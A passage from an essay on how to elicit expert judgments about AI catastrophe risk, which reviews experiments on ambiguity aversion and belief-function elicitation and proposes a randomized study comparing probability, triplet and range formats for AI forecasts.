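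Five of the 29 scientists (17%) had such a preference at one or more of their three values. To find out whether unknown odds were the reason, Millner and colleagues also gave everyone a version of Ellsberg's problem, which showed who disliked unknown odds in general. Three of the nine who did also failed the climate test, compared with two of the other 20. These counts are small, and the difference was significant only at the 10% level (p = 0.083). The link was somewhat stronger for bets on the high values, about which the temperature record provides the least information (p = 0.045).

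So single probabilities described the choices of 24 of the 29 scientists. Millner and colleagues emphasize the other five and expect more scientists to fail the test on less studied questions, which would include AI catastrophe. But passing the test doesn't show that someone's evidence is good. A scientist who knew nothing, assigned every outcome the same probability and didn't mind unknown odds would pass every time. The test shows how people feel about betting when they have little evidence, whereas Lohn wants to know how much evidence they have.

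Millner and colleagues recommend running such a test before asking experts for ranges of probabilities. Nobody could collect on bets about an existential catastrophe, but organizers could run the test on AI questions that will have answers within a year.

### What this means for Lohn's two questions

The experiments suggest that experts would need training before they could answer Lohn's two questions. Curley's students gave usable answers after careful training, and the auditors also studied examples first. Without training, some AI experts would probably treat everything they are not certain of as evidence for the other side, as people did in 1994.

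Each auditor used only one format, so the auditors' results don't show whether experts who had just stated a probability would repeat it in answer to the new questions. Asking about the evidence first and the probability afterwards would be safer.

The answers to Lohn's questions can add up to more than 1. Curley's students and the auditors avoided this because their forms included a place for uncommitted mass and required a total of 1. An AI survey could use three boxes: evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it, and not settled by the evidence. Some experts might fill in the first two and put the remainder in the third, but they would at least see that figure before submitting it.

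Lohn's brief also mentions the option of asking directly how plausible a catastrophe is. These experiments give no support for that approach, because the students and auditors supplied masses and the researchers calculated any Plausibility from those.

Lohn words the question in two ways, and asking how strong the evidence is has more support than asking how certain the expert is. Curley cites a 1992 study by Briggs and Krantz in which people could judge the strength of a designated piece of evidence separately from other relevant evidence. AI experts who can do this could report what their own unpublished work supports, apart from the papers that everyone has read. An analyst needs that information to avoid counting the shared papers many times.

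Practice is harder to provide, because nobody ever learns that the correct Belief was 0.3, whereas people who forecast elections find out whether they were right. Trainers could use artificial cases with known answers, such as Lohn's die with three hidden faces or a witness with a known record of accuracy. These would teach experts what the scale means, but not how strongly an experiment on deceptive chatbots supports a prediction about 2100.

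### A study that would compare the formats

A forecasting organization could settle several of these questions with AI forecasts that come due within a year. It would recruit AI experts and experienced forecasters, train everyone for an hour and assign each person at random to one of five groups:

| Group | What each person states | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A probability | Baseline |
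| 2 | A probability, then answers to Lohn's two questions | Tests Lohn's proposal as written |
| 3 | A triplet in three boxes, then a probability | Shows whether the order and the form matter |
| 4 | A probability, then the range where they expect it to be in a month | Tests the Bayesian alternative |
| 5 | How surprised they would be by each answer, then a probability | Tests ranks |

Half of the questions should be about events with a long record, such as whether the top score on an established benchmark will pass a given level by June. The other half should be about events with almost no record, such as whether a type of accident that has never happened will occur. People who understand the triplet should report more ignorance on the second half. Because of what happened with the auditors, the organizers should also phrase each question positively for half of the participants and negatively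 for the rest.

After two weeks, everyone would answer some of the questions again without new information, to show how stable their answers are. Then they would read a short briefing with evidence they had not seen, such as unpublished test results, and revise their answers. If people can report their own ignorance reliably, those who reported more of it should change their probabilities more. The briefings would have to be informative, since even a very ignorant person has no reason to change an answer after reading something irrelevant.

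The fourth group matters most for the dispute with Bayesians. If the range in which people expect their future probability to fall predicts their revisions as well as the triplet does, organizers can keep asking for probabilities and add one question about that range. If the triplet predicts revisions better, belief functions add something that forecasters can't easily express otherwise.

The organizers could also compare the Brier scores of the first and third groups to check whether thinking about the evidence first makes the probabilities more accurate. They should pay only for accurate probabilities, because no standard scoring rule rewards honest ranges. Success on questions like these would not show that experts can judge the evidence about an existential catastrophe. But if they can't give stable triplets for a benchmark score, there is little point in asking them for triplets about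 the year 2100.

Lohn's main aim is better communication, so the study also needs to test how readers understand the forecasts. The organizers could show each government staff member the forecasts in only one format, then ask which risks more research would clarify and which need action now. They should include at least one risk with a Plausibility of 0.997 and a Belief of 0.001, and count how many readers think it is almost certain to happen.
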